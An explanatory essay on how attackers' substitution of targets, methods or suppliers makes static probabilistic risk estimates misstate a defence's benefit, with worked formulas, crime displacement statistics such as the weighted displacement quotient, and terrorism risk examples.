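# How attacker substitution biases static estimates of defensive risk reduction

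## What a static estimate of risk reduction holds fixed

Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for estimating the expected harm from a hazard. Engineers developed it for events that nobody intends, such as storms and reactor accidents. The analyst breaks the event into steps, estimates a probability for each step and multiplies the probabilities. American agencies later applied it to terrorism, and it is a natural way to value almost any defence, whether a lock, a checkpoint, a fraud filter or a safeguard on an AI model. The analyst estimates the expected harm without the defence and subtracts the expected harm with it.

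Attackers who meet a defence may go elsewhere and do harm there. A static estimate then counts some harm as prevented when it has only moved.

### The risk formula

The version most common in work on terrorism has three terms:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

RAND, an American policy research organisation, defined each term precisely in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage if it occurs. A hotel and a fortified military base might face the same chance of a car bomb, but the bomb is more likely to do serious damage at the hotel. Consequence is the expected size of the damage, in deaths, injuries or money, if the attack succeeds. The product of the three is the expected damage over the period.

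Suppose a railway station faces a 10 percent chance of a bombing each year. A bomb has a 60 percent chance of injuring at least one person, and when it does, it injures 50 on average. Expected injuries are 0.1 × 0.6 × 50, or 3 a year. The operator then installs bag screening, which cuts that 60 percent chance to 30 percent. Expected injuries fall to 1.5 a year, and the operator reports that screening has halved the risk.

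According to RAND, one advantage of the formula is that each term has its own remedies. Intelligence work and pursuit of the attackers reduce threat, barriers and detection reduce vulnerability, and emergency preparedness reduces consequence. This separation also makes the error possible, because an analyst who assigns barriers to vulnerability can change that term and leave threat and consequence fixed.

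A static estimate of risk reduction assumes that the number of attackers and their choice of target and method stay as they were before the defence. The station operator's calculation is a static estimate, although it states no assumption about behaviour. The 10 percent depends on how many people want to bomb something, how many of them would pick this station, and how many would carry the bomb in a bag rather than drive it up to the entrance. By leaving the 10 percent unchanged, the operator assumes that screening affects none of these.

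The Department of Homeland Security has used static estimates of risk reduction. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a committee of outside experts described how the department scored the security of whole districts. Experts rated fences, gates, access control and similar features, and the department averaged the ratings into a single index. In an illustration with notional data for downtown Chicago, the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after some buildings were hardened, and the presenters claimed this 31.06 percent rise as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The department used changes in the index to measure how much it had reduced risk. The committee could not tell how, or whether, this measure accounted for threat and consequence. It also rightly objected to the four significant figures, but rounding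 would not have fixed the larger problem. An attacker who found downtown Chicago too well guarded might have gone to another part of the city, and no version of the index would have reflected that.

### Why the assumption suits rivers and valves

For floods the static calculation is mostly sound. The National Research Council traces the formula back to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. In a modern flood study, threat is the yearly chance that the river carries a given volume of water, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails to hold it, and consequence is the loss to property on the flood plain. A higher levee lowers vulnerability without changing threat, because the rain upstream does not depend on the levee's height. The Council notes that an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10, or more, is not unusual even in mature risk assessments, but rainfall gives an analyst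 no reason to expect a bias towards overstating the levee's benefit.

Even with floods, one term in the risk estimate can change because residents respond to the defence. Better protection tends to attract building on the flood plain, so a flood that does get through destroys more. The Council lists this tendency among the deeper uncertainties in flood work.

A reactor valve, like a river, does not respond to defenses, so it does not stick more often because an engineer has fitted a backup somewhere else. The first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents treated failures as basically random. Norman Rasmussen, who led the study, wrote in 1976 that for deliberate human action "such an assumption is surely not valid", in a passage that the Council quotes.

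Thirty years later the Department of Homeland Security made the assumption anyway, in its 2006 assessment of biological attacks. In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another expert committee found that the department's modellers had treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. The committee objected that terrorists look at the defences they can see, anticipate others, and pick means and targets that are likely to get them the result they want. It added that national defensive investments are too large to hide. Attackers can respond to defences without knowing anything about the risk assessment, since a bomber at the railway station only has to notice the queue for the scanners.

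The formula is still used despite these criticisms. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk and found that the literature was still organised around threat, vulnerability and consequence, and that the usual probabilistic calculation leaves out the defender's actions. The National Research Council had accepted the three terms as a way of thinking about risk but rejected their product as a tool for calculating terrorism risk, because a choice that changes one term also affects the others. Specialists still disagree about how far more accurate probabilities could fix this problem, and Cox (2008) criticises the formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*.

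### Local effect and net effect

The local effect of a defence is the fall in harm at the place, target or method it protects. The net effect is the fall in harm over all targets and methods open to the same attackers. Guerette's guide for American police, *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (2009), gives a hypothetical case in which a police operation cuts crime in one area by 100 offences but pushes 50 offences into the area used for comparison, so the local effect is 100 and the net effect is 50.

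Which of the two a defender cares about depends on whom the defender answers to. In the slides of a talk also called *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*, Guerette quotes a police officer who knew that offenders would go elsewhere, but "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care". That position is at least coherent for a force that answers to one town, but it is inadequate for a national government or for anyone who claims to have made the public safer.

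The static estimate and the local effect are easy to confuse, but they can differ even when the analyst has every probability right. The static estimate is calculated by assuming that attackers don't change their behaviour, while the local effect is the actual change in injuries at the station. If some would-be bombers see the scanners and go to a bus depot instead, injuries at the station fall by more than the operator calculated, because there are fewer attempts as well as fewer successes. A follow-up study at the station would therefore not expose the error, and would seem to show that the operator had underestimated the scanners' benefit.

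Guerette calls displacement "benign" when the relocated crime does less harm than the original, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and "malign" when it does more. Both definitions compare harm, so a count of attacks can mislead. A defence that drives away half its attackers might keep most of its value or leave the public worse off than before, depending on how much harm each displaced attempt does.

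In practice, nobody can observe all of the net effect. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), Clarke and Weisburd pass on a warning from the criminologist Ken Pease. If thwarted burglars scatter into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing in many different places, the increase in each will be too small to distinguish from normal variation in crime rates, even if every burglar has carried on offending. Finding no displacement nearby is therefore some evidence against displacement, but it does not rule it out.

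### What attackers do about a defence

Substitution, which crime researchers call displacement, happens when a defence leads an attacker to switch to another target, place, time, method or supplier. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cites a scheme for marking household property to deter burglars. Burglaries of homes fell while burglaries of businesses rose, as one would expect if some burglars had switched from homes to businesses.

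In evasion, by contrast, the attacker defeats the defence while keeping the same target and method. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, cocaine traffickers kept using it with the help of port employees, who bypassed security checks for them or gave them information and access cards. CREST classes this as displacement too, of the "perpetrator" kind, because a new type of offender had become involved. The traffickers themselves, though, were still moving drugs through the same port, now with a way past its checks.

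Adaptation consists of evasion and substitution. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers both under *Threat Shifting*, in which attackers change some part of their intent or targeting to "avoid and/or overcome" a safeguard. Combining them is fine for a glossary but awkward for measurement, because they affect harm at the defended point differently. Evasion raises it again, so a defender who keeps counting there will eventually see the change. Substitution keeps the count there low, so the defense still appears to be working very well.

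Some attackers simply give up, which is deterrence. Clarke and Weisburd cite the drop in motorcycle theft after Germany required riders to wear helmets, which made an opportunistic thief without one conspicuous. Thieves did not shift substantially to cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offered the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars were generally harder to steal and that bicycles were less useful as transport. They reserve "deterrence" for offenders who fear arrest and use "discouragement" when a crime has become more trouble than it is worth, but "deterrence" can cover both here because the motive doesn't affect the amount of harm prevented. A static estimate omits deterrence as well as substitution, and omitting deterrence makes it understate the defence's benefit.

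A defence can also reduce attacks on targets that it does not cover. Clarke and Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits and described it as the reverse of displacement. *Step 13*, a lesson for crime analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, includes the standard illustration, from the University of Surrey in England. The university put a surveillance camera on a mast to watch its car parks, but buildings blocked the camera's view of one. Theft and vandalism fell in that car park as well, probably because potential thieves had heard about the camera but not about its blind spot.

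Substitution itself takes several forms. For a burglar who breaks into flats by day, they might look like this:

- Place: the burglar goes to another building.
- Time: the burglar comes in the evening.
- Target: the burglar tries houses.
- Method: the burglar picks locks, having previously looked for unlocked doors.
- Type of offence: the burglar takes up another kind of theft.
- Supplier: the burglar's usual source of lock picks stops selling them, and the burglar buys from someone else.

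The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists the first five in similar terms. The usual lists of displacement types omit a change of supplier, perhaps because a burglar needs little from other people. A change of supplier matters a great deal when attackers have to buy or borrow what they use and the defence is one provider's refusal to serve them.

These categories are not always easy to tell apart. A burglar who has always picked locks and now picks a better one has evaded the defence, while one who used to try door handles and has learned to pick locks has changed method. Guerette also sets aside cases where new offenders take the place of those who have stopped or gone to prison. He calls this replacement, since no offender has moved. Replacement still makes a static estimate inaccurate, because the estimate holds the number of attackers constant.

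A static estimate gives a defence full credit for every attack it would stop, which assumes that thwarted attackers do not turn to something else. Sceptics of crime prevention have often assumed the opposite, that thwarted offenders will. Clarke and Weisburd describe this as the main theoretical objection to measures that work by removing opportunities. If the sceptics are right, a defence achieves almost nothing, however much attacks fall at the defended point. Both positions assume an answer that in fact depends on the attackers and the alternatives they have. A defender needs to know how far the local effect differs from the net effect, under what conditions, and how soon after the defence goes up the gap appears.

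## How to calculate net risk reduction from local risk reduction

A short formula gives the size of the error in a static estimate. Suppose attackers make N attempts a year at option A, which may be a target, a place or a method. Each attempt succeeds with probability pA, and a success does harm hA. A defence then lowers the probability of success to pA′. If all N attempts stay at A,

Static estimate = N × hA × (pA − pA′)

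Now let the attackers respond. A fraction d of the attempts (the displaced fraction) moves to option B, where an attempt succeeds with probability pB and a success does harm hB. Attackers give up on a further fraction q (the deterred fraction). The remaining 1 − d − q stay at A and meet the defence. The harm before the defence was N × pA × hA. Subtracting the harm from attempts that stay and attempts that move gives

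Net effect = N × [pA × hA − (1 − d − q) × pA′ × hA − d × pB × hB]

This is plain arithmetic from the definitions, not a result from the literature on crime or terrorism, and the same goes for the conditions that follow from it. The error is the difference between the two formulas:

Static estimate − net effect = N × [d × pB × hB − (d + q) × pA′ × hA]

The first term in the brackets is harm at B that the static estimate omits. The second is harm that the static estimate still counts at A from attackers who have left. The static estimate is therefore too high when the first term, d × pB × hB, exceeds the second, (d + q) × pA′ × hA, and too low when the first is smaller.

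If nobody gives up, the condition for an overestimate becomes pB × hB > pA′ × hA, meaning that an attempt at B does more harm on average than an attempt at the defended A. The static estimate can therefore be too high even if B is much less damaging than A was before the defence.

### A worked example

Burglars make 100 attempts a year on the warehouses of an industrial estate (N = 100). Half succeed (pA = 0.5), and each success does one unit of harm. New alarms cut the success rate to 10 percent (pA′ = 0.1). Burglars move 40 of these attempts to shops in the town (d = 0.4), where 30 percent succeed (pB = 0.3), and abandon another 10 (q = 0.1).

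The static estimate is 100 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 40 units. If a shop burglary does as much harm as a warehouse burglary, the 50 attempts that stay at the warehouses cause 5 units of harm and the 40 that move to shops cause 12. Total harm falls from 50 to 17, a net effect of 33. The retained share, which is the net effect divided by the static estimate, is 82.5 percent, so the static estimate needs a discount of 17.5 percent. Harm at the warehouses alone falls from 50 to 5, so the local effect is 45 units, which is larger than both the static estimate and the net effect.

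The result depends heavily on how much harm a shop burglary does:

| Harm per success at B (hB) | Displaced harm | Net effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 42 | 105% |
| 1 | 12 | 33 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 36 | 9 | 22.5% |
| 3.75 | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 60 | −15 | −37.5% |

The static estimate is correct when hB is about 0.42. When hB is above 3.75, the defence backfires, meaning it leaves the public worse off than no defence at all. In general, a defence backfires when the displaced harm, d × pB × hB, exceeds the local effect, pA × hA − (1 − d − q) × pA′ × hA. The warehouse owners' losses fall by 90 percent in every row of the table.

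The retained share can also be written without N or any units of harm. Let e be the proportion by which the defence cuts the success rate at A (0.8 for the alarms). Let r be the expected harm of an attempt at B divided by the expected harm of an attempt at the undefended A (0.6 when hB is 1). Then

Retained share = 1 − [d × r − (d + q) × (1 − e)] ÷ e

If a defence stops every attempt it meets, e is 1 and the retained share is 1 − d × r. Perfect alarms would raise the static estimate from 40 to 50 but the net effect only from 33 to 38, because half the burglars have already left. This assumes that better alarms drive no more burglars away.

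If attackers scatter over several alternatives, the formula's last term becomes a sum, with a separate fraction, success rate and harm for each. To account for evasion, pA′ should be estimated for attackers who have had time to learn the alarm's weaknesses. Both pA′ and d change as attackers learn, so a yearly figure averages over those changes. The formula has no term for diffusion of benefits. It also assumes that attackers who move make as many attempts as before, which overstates the displaced harm if shops take longer to burgle.

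### Attackers who want the harm that defenders count

The backfire in the table looks odd because burglars who wanted to do as much damage as possible would already have been targeting shops. With hB at 5, a burglar could expect 1.5 units from an attempt on a shop and only 0.5 from one on a warehouse.

A defence cannot backfire if each attacker picks the available option with the highest expected harm, measures harm as the defender does, knows the odds, bears no costs and always attacks something. If the attacker chose A before the defence, pA × hA was at least as large as pB × hB for every available B. After the defence lowers pA to pA′, the attacker takes the larger of pA′ × hA and the highest pB × hB. Neither exceeds pA × hA, so expected harm cannot rise. It also cannot fall below pA′ × hA, the level the static estimate assumes. The net risk reduction therefore lies between zero and the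 static estimate. This is again a derivation, not a published finding. It applies to each attacker separately, so it still holds if some attackers can reach options that others can't.

The lower end of that range is a real possibility. If the burglars all reasoned this way and hB were 1, they would all move to the shops, where an attempt does 0.3 units of harm instead of 0.1. The net effect would be 20, half the static estimate. Alarms that cut the warehouse success rate only to 30 percent would have done as well, and money spent on better ones would have been wasted until someone protected the shops. If shops had been as attractive as warehouses from the start, the alarms would not have reduced total harm at all.

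### What breaks the bound

McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, model an attacker who weighs the chance of success and the gain from it against the loss from failure and the cost of the attack. The attacker's expected payoff equals the defender's expected loss under four assumptions: the attacker wants to maximise total loss, knows as much as the defender about the chances and the damage, does not expect to survive, and faces costs that are negligible next to the gain. Real attackers rarely fit this description.

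Errors are easiest to see when they come from ignoring the effort an attack takes. Suppose that a successful shop burglary does 3 units of harm, so that an attempt is worth 0.9 to a burglar, but planning it takes effort equivalent to 0.5. The burglar nets 0.4 from the shop and 0.5 from the warehouse, and so chooses the warehouse. The alarms reduce the warehouse's value to 0.1, and the burglar goes to the shop. The easier warehouse burglary had been keeping burglars away from the more harmful shop burglary, so with 100 such attempts, harm rises from 50 to 90. The static estimate shows a 40-unit reduction in harm, but harm actually increases by 40 units.

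Costs can also raise the net effect above the static estimate. If an attempt on a warehouse costs 0.2 and the burglar has no other option worth trying, the alarms turn an expected profit of 0.3 into a loss of 0.1. The burglar stops, so the alarms prevent all 50 units of harm, not just the 40 in the static estimate.

The bound also fails when attackers have goals other than harm. A thief wants money and may not care about the injuries that a defender counts. Guerette's guide for the COPS Office, the US Justice Department's community policing office, gives the example of burglaries falling in a protected area while armed robberies rise next to it. The two crimes may be close substitutes for someone who needs cash, with burglary slightly preferable while it was easy, but armed robbery leaves victims much worse off.

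Attackers' mistaken beliefs can push net risk reduction below the lower bound or above the upper one. A burglar who has always targeted warehouses may not learn how poorly protected the shops are until the alarms prompt a search for other targets, which then leads to more harm. Burglars who wrongly believe that every warehouse in the county has new alarms will also stay away from unprotected ones. Similarly, the University of Surrey's camera reduced crime in a car park outside its view.

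The bound can fail even when attackers value exactly what defenders fear, if they don't always choose the most damaging option. McGill and colleagues model an invented chemical plant where attackers might carry a bomb in, drive one in, or deliver one by air. They divide attempts in proportion to the expected damage of each kind of attack. The truck bomb is the most damaging, and half the attempts on the plant's tank use it. Better detection at an inner zone of the plant raises the yearly risk from $18,899 to $19,003, and better detection with warning signs at the outer zone raises it to $19,248. Guards rarely stop a truck even after detecting it, so these measures mainly obstruct people on foot, and attempts shift towards trucks. Vehicle barriers cut the risk to $2,935.

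McGill and colleagues argue that their four assumptions give an upper bound on risk, because attackers with other aims would spend more of their effort on less damaging attacks. That argument applies to the level of risk and doesn't carry over to the reduction in risk from a defence. To be cautious, an analyst might assume that attackers maximise harm. But if attackers always choose the worst option, the calculation can't show a defence backfiring, so the assumption is a poor worst case for judging whether a defence is worth having.

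### The weighted displacement quotient

Evaluators rarely observe d. Police records do show how many crimes occurred in each area before and after a defence, and Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, devised a statistic that uses such counts. Their weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) needs a treated area, a surrounding buffer where displaced crime seems most likely to go, and a control area that shows the general trend. Let A, B and C be the crime counts in the treated area, the buffer and the control area, with 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after:

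WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The numerator measures how crime in the buffer changed relative to the control area, and the denominator does the same for the treated area. Suppose crime falls from 100 to 60 in the treated area and rises from 200 to 212 in the buffer, while the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.212 − 0.200, or 0.012, and the denominator is 0.06 − 0.10, or −0.04. The quotient is −0.3, so for every 10 crimes the scheme prevented in the treated area, 3 appeared in the buffer.

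*Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) reproduces Bowers and Johnson's guide to reading the quotient. The table below adds a last column showing the net effect each range implies when a scheme has reduced crime in the treated area.

| WDQ | Interpretation | Net effect ÷ local effect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion of benefits exceeds the direct effect | Above 2 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion, but smaller than the direct effect | Between 1 and 2 |
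| 0 | Neither displacement nor diffusion | 1 |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement, but smaller than the direct effect | Between 0 and 1 |
| About −1 | Displacement cancels the direct effect | About 0 |
| Below −1 | The scheme is worse than doing nothing | Below 0 |

The last column is 1 + WDQ, which equals the total net effect divided by the effect in the treated area. Guerette's COPS Office guide calculates the total net effect by adding the crimes prevented in the treated area and the buffer, after adjusting both for the trend in the control area. In the example, the scheme prevented 40 crimes in the treated area and 28 overall, so 1 + WDQ is 28/40, or 0.7.

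The identity helps check published figures. The guide works through a project in Lancashire, England, where crime fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide reports a quotient of 0.411, but those counts give 0.26, which agrees with the guide's total of about 131 crimes prevented, about 104 of them in the treated area.

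The figure 1 + WDQ compares the net effect with the local effect, so it differs slightly from the retained share, which compares the net effect with the static estimate. In the warehouse example, the local effect was 45 and the displaced harm was 12, so the WDQ was −0.27. Multiplying the measured local effect of 45 by 0.73 gives the correct net effect of 33. Multiplying the static estimate of 40 by 0.73 gives 29, which is too low because the static estimate omits the benefit from attempts that left the warehouses.

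The quotient is also unreliable when the scheme has had little effect, because its denominator is then close to zero. Bowers and Johnson held that evaluators can attribute displacement to a scheme only if crime fell in the treated area, and a police operation in Camden, New Jersey, shows why. According to Ratcliffe and Breen, violent crime during the operation rose 7.7 percent in the treated area and 6.6 percent in the rest of the city, while the buffer improved by 53.8 percent. The quotient was −108.5, which would usually be read as a very bad result. After the operation, vehicle crime had fallen by 31.6 percent in the treated area and 30.4 percent in the rest of the city. That narrowly passes Bowers and Johnson's test, but the quotient was still −42.5.

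### What the quotient misses

The quotient detects displacement only within the buffer the evaluator has drawn. Ratcliffe and Breen warn that if the buffer is too small, displaced crimes may land in the control area, where they distort the estimate twice. Suppose that, in the earlier example, another 20 crimes moved from the treated area to distant parts of the control area, raising its count from 1,000 to 1,020. The true net effect is now 40 − 12 − 20, or 8 crimes prevented. But the quotient improves from −0.3 to −0.19, and the total net effect formula gives 34 crimes prevented. The 20 crimes are left out of the displacement count, and they also appear to be part of a general upward trend that the treatment held back in the treated area.

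If the buffer is very large, its ordinary crime hides the few displaced offences. The buffer need not touch the treated area. Ratcliffe and Breen suggest that an offender from one housing project might pass through an industrial district to reach another, but analysts have to consider this before they draw the buffer. Even a well-drawn buffer shows only the total change in crime within it. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) point out in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* that displacement and diffusion can occur together, with crime getting worse in some places and better in others. If the two effects are equal, they cancel out and the quotient is zero.

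A quotient that counts only the original crime misses changes of method or offence. Under the COPS Office guide, evaluators can in principle use other targets, tactics or times of day as the "buffer" instead of a place, as long as there is a logical reason to expect offenders to turn to them. But the data often make this difficult. According to the guide, offenders may switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, or that victims seldom report, such as shoplifting.

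The quotient also leaves out severity. If the 12 extra crimes in the buffer were robberies, each three times as harmful as the crimes they replaced, the net reduction would be equivalent to 4 of the original crimes instead of 28, but the quotient would still be −0.3. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) weights crimes by harm in a related statistic, which helps if the evaluator has counted the right crimes.

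Chance may be a bigger problem than any of these. The quotient has no standard error, and Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, propose replacing it with a difference. They subtract the change in a matched control area from the change in the treated area, do the same for the buffer and its own matched control, and add the two results. If crimes occur at random at a steady average rate, the variance of this total is the sum of all eight crime counts.

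If matched control areas stay at 100 and 200 crimes, their test gives an estimated net effect of 28 crimes prevented in the example. The standard error is about 34, so the 95 percent interval runs from 95 crimes prevented to 39 crimes added. The fall of 40 in the treated area is barely distinguishable from chance, and the rise of 12 in the buffer, with a standard error of 28, is well within what chance could produce. A study of this size could therefore miss displacement large enough to cancel the benefit. Wheeler and Ratcliffe similarly note that in very small areas, with about 5 crimes in each, a scheme would have to prevent more than 12 crimes to produce a significant result.

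### Why d and the harm at B belong together

Because the data leave d and hB so uncertain, modelers usually give each a range of values and run the calculation many times with random draws. The displaced harm depends on the product of d and hB, and the average of that product equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. Drawing d and hB independently treats the covariance as zero, which makes the average displaced harm wrong if the two are correlated.

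d and hB are often correlated. For example, the analyst may not know whether burglars have a good alternative to the warehouses. If they do, more of them will move to it and each will do more harm there. Suppose the other numbers stay as before, but d is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and hB is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The result depends on how these values are paired. If they are independent, the average net effect is 21 and the alarms backfire in a quarter of cases. If the high values always occur together, the net effect is either 37 or −7, so the average is 15 and the alarms backfire half the time. If the more harmful alternative is so difficult that few burglars attempt it, the high value of one occurs with the low value of the other. The average is then 27 and the alarms never backfire.

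Attackers' capability may also be correlated with whether they move to a new target. The COPS Office guide expects career criminals to move on and opportunists to give up, though it warns that much of the theory behind such expectations is untested. If that expectation is right, the burglars who move to B are more capable than the average burglar at A was, and pB and hB should describe those burglars. An analyst who estimates pB from shop burglars in general will understate the displaced harm.

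## How attackers choose among the options left open

The net-effect formula needs a displaced fraction d and a deterred fraction q. An analyst can guess both, or can model how attackers choose before and after the defence and take the fractions from the difference. The simplest model of this kind gives each option a weight for its attractiveness and divides attempts in proportion:

Share of option i = weight of option i ÷ sum of all weights

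McGill and colleagues use this rule for their chemical plant. They calculate each weight from the attacker's point of view:

Weight = V × [P × G − (1 − P) × L − C]

V is the chance that the attacker knows about the option, P is the attacker's estimate of the chance of success, G is the gain from success, L is the loss from failure and C is the cost of attacking. An option with a negative payoff gets a weight of zero. A defence can change any of these terms. Guards lower P, the prospect of prison raises L, and a fake camera may lower P without changing the true chance of success.

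Suppose burglars choose among warehouses, shops, houses and staying at home, with weights of 50, 20, 10 and 20. New alarms cut the warehouses' weight to 10, so the weights now add up to 60.

| Option | Weight before | Share before | Weight after | Share after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses (A) | 50 | 50% | 10 | 16.7% | −33.3 |
| Shops (B) | 20 | 20% | 20 | 33.3% | +13.3 |
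| Houses (C) | 10 | 10% | 10 | 16.7% | +6.7 |
| No burglary | 20 | 20% | 20 | 33.3% | +13.3 |

Of the 33.3 percentage points that leave the warehouses, 20 (60 percent) go to shops and houses and 13.3 (40 percent) go to no burglary. d and q are fractions of all the attempts that used to happen at the warehouses, so dividing these figures by the original 50 points gives d = 0.4 and q = 0.27. The remaining third of the attempts stay at the warehouses.

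Under this rule, better alarms drive more burglars away from the warehouses but don't affect where they go. Those who leave always split 20 : 10 : 20 among shops, houses and staying home. If the alarms cut the warehouses' weight to zero, all the warehouse burglars leave. Of these, 60% switch to shops or houses and 40% stay home, so d is 0.6 and q is 0.4.

### The no-attack option

The results in this example depend heavily on the weight of staying at home. Without that option, the same alarms displace 60 percent of warehouse attempts and deter none. If its weight is 80 instead of 20, they displace 20 percent and deter 53 percent. The displaced fraction therefore varies by a factor of three with a weight that nobody can observe directly, since the police keep no record of burglaries that were never attempted.

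McGill and colleagues leave out the option of giving up. They assume a fixed yearly number of attacks of a given type, such as bombings, and divide it among the targets. An attack deterred from one target therefore always moves to another, unless no target offers a positive payoff. This sets q to zero without evidence about the attackers, and it biases the estimated net effect downwards if some attackers would have given up.

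They acknowledge that the yearly number would not stay constant, because attackers also switch between types of attack. As a fallback, they drop the yearly number and compare how attractive the types are. This shows how risk divides among bombs, chemicals and so on, but it produces no annual total, so it can't show how much a defence reduces total harm.

### When one option is a near copy of another

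Proportional shifting does not account for how similar the options are. Suppose B is a second warehouse estate across the road instead of a row of shops. A burglar who has a van, tools for roller doors and a buyer for bulk goods will probably move to B. But the weights have not changed, so the formula still sends only 40 percent of the departing burglars to B and another 40 percent home. It assumes that the ratio between two options' shares never depends on what else is available, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

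Grouping similar options fixes this. The burglar first chooses a kind of target and then a particular one. Before the alarms, warehouses as a group have 70 percent of the choices, houses 10 percent and staying at home 20 percent. If estate B is such a good substitute for A that the alarms don't change the choice between these groups, warehouses keep their 70 percent. The two estates now split it 10:20, which gives A 23.3 percent and B 46.7 percent. B gains all 26.7 percentage points that A loses, so d is 0.53 and q is zero. The model then predicts no fall in burglaries, whereas without grouping it predicts a fall of a sixth, from 80 per 100 choices to 67.

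Most pairs of targets are partly similar, so the analyst also needs to know how much a group of similar targets loses its appeal to attackers when one member gets harder to attack. Economists estimate this from records of past choices with a nested logit model. McGill and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which a group is as appealing as its best member. Under this rule, neither adding a copy of an existing target nor defending one of two identical targets changes the group's appeal.

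They apply the rule to parts of a site and to whole sites, but not to the routes by which an attacker might reach one tank. They list three routes for carrying a bomb in by hand (through the forest, through the main gate and by water) and one for driving it in. The three hand-carried routes together get 18 percent of the attempts on the tank. If the analyst grouped them and counted only the best, their combined share would be 10 percent, even though the attackers are the same. Adding another footpath to the list would raise the 18 percent further.

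### Attackers who research their options first

Weights describe what attackers want given what they know now. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that terrorists can investigate several plans before committing to one. The defender then has to predict a choice that depends on facts the attackers have not yet discovered.

In their example, a terrorist who cares only about succeeding can carry out one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan's target, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack on either target to 200,000.

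A conventional analysis predicts an attack by plan B, so it recommends spending everything on defending against B. It estimates that this would save 540,000 expected lives (0.6 × 900,000), compared with 480,000 if the spending were split.

Now suppose that the terrorist can find out in advance whether B would work, but can't do the same for A. There is a 60 percent chance that the answer is yes, and the terrorist goes ahead with B. Otherwise the terrorist falls back on A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Defending B alone still saves 540,000 lives, because it does nothing about A. Splitting the budget now saves

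0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

so the defender who prepared only for the likelier plan has chosen the worse defence.

Strictly speaking, this is not substitution, because the terrorist switches to A because of the research, not the defence. The defence lowers the death toll without changing the chance of success, so a terrorist who cares only about success has no reason to react to it. But reconnaissance also reveals new barriers and guards, and a terrorist who found that these had ruined plan B would switch in the same way.

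Research matters only when it can change the terrorist's choice. If the findings could only put an attack's chance of success between 40 and 80 percent for B and between 25 and 35 percent for A, the terrorist would pick B regardless, and defending B alone would be right.

### Choosing a defence without knowing the probabilities

A defender often doesn't know what attackers can find out. Brown and Cox therefore propose replacing the single probability of each attack with an uncertainty set, which lists every combination of attack probabilities that fits what the defender knows. The defender then makes a robust choice by picking the defence whose worst result over the whole set is least bad.

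The attack probabilities below are theirs, and the expected deaths follow from their other figures.

| What the terrorist can research | Chance of attack by A | Chance of attack by B | Deaths if B alone is defended | Deaths if the budget is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

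The worst case is 612,000 deaths if the defender protects only A, 342,000 if the defender protects only B, and 144,000 if the defender splits the budget. Splitting is therefore the robust choice, but it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the terrorist cannot research anything.

Brown and Cox describe the last row as the lowest risk to the defender, because a terrorist who learns that neither plan would work stays at home. That row has the fewest attacks but not the fewest deaths, since every attack that goes ahead is certain to succeed. Without any defence, expected deaths would be 720,000 in that row and 600,000 in the first. In this example, well-informed attackers attempt fewer attacks but are expected to kill more people.

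The same worst-case method works when a defender can't estimate the displaced fraction, d, precisely. The defender compares defences at the worst value of d that the evidence allows, instead of averaging over possible values. The result depends heavily on which attacker plans the defender considers, because a single far-fetched plan can determine the choice, while a plan that nobody thought of has no effect on it.

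### Why past success rates can mislead

The estimate also needs a success rate for displaced attackers at their new target. Brown and Cox use an invented set of records to show that the obvious source, the record of past attacks there, can give a badly wrong rate.

| | Success rate by method A | Success rate by method B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
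| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A, even though B's overall success rate is a quarter of A's. B's average is low because most of the attackers who attempt it are ordinary. If the defence pushes the elite from A to B, their success rate rises from 50 percent to 91 percent. An analyst who sees only the top row would defend against A and wrongly expect the displaced attackers to fail far more often.

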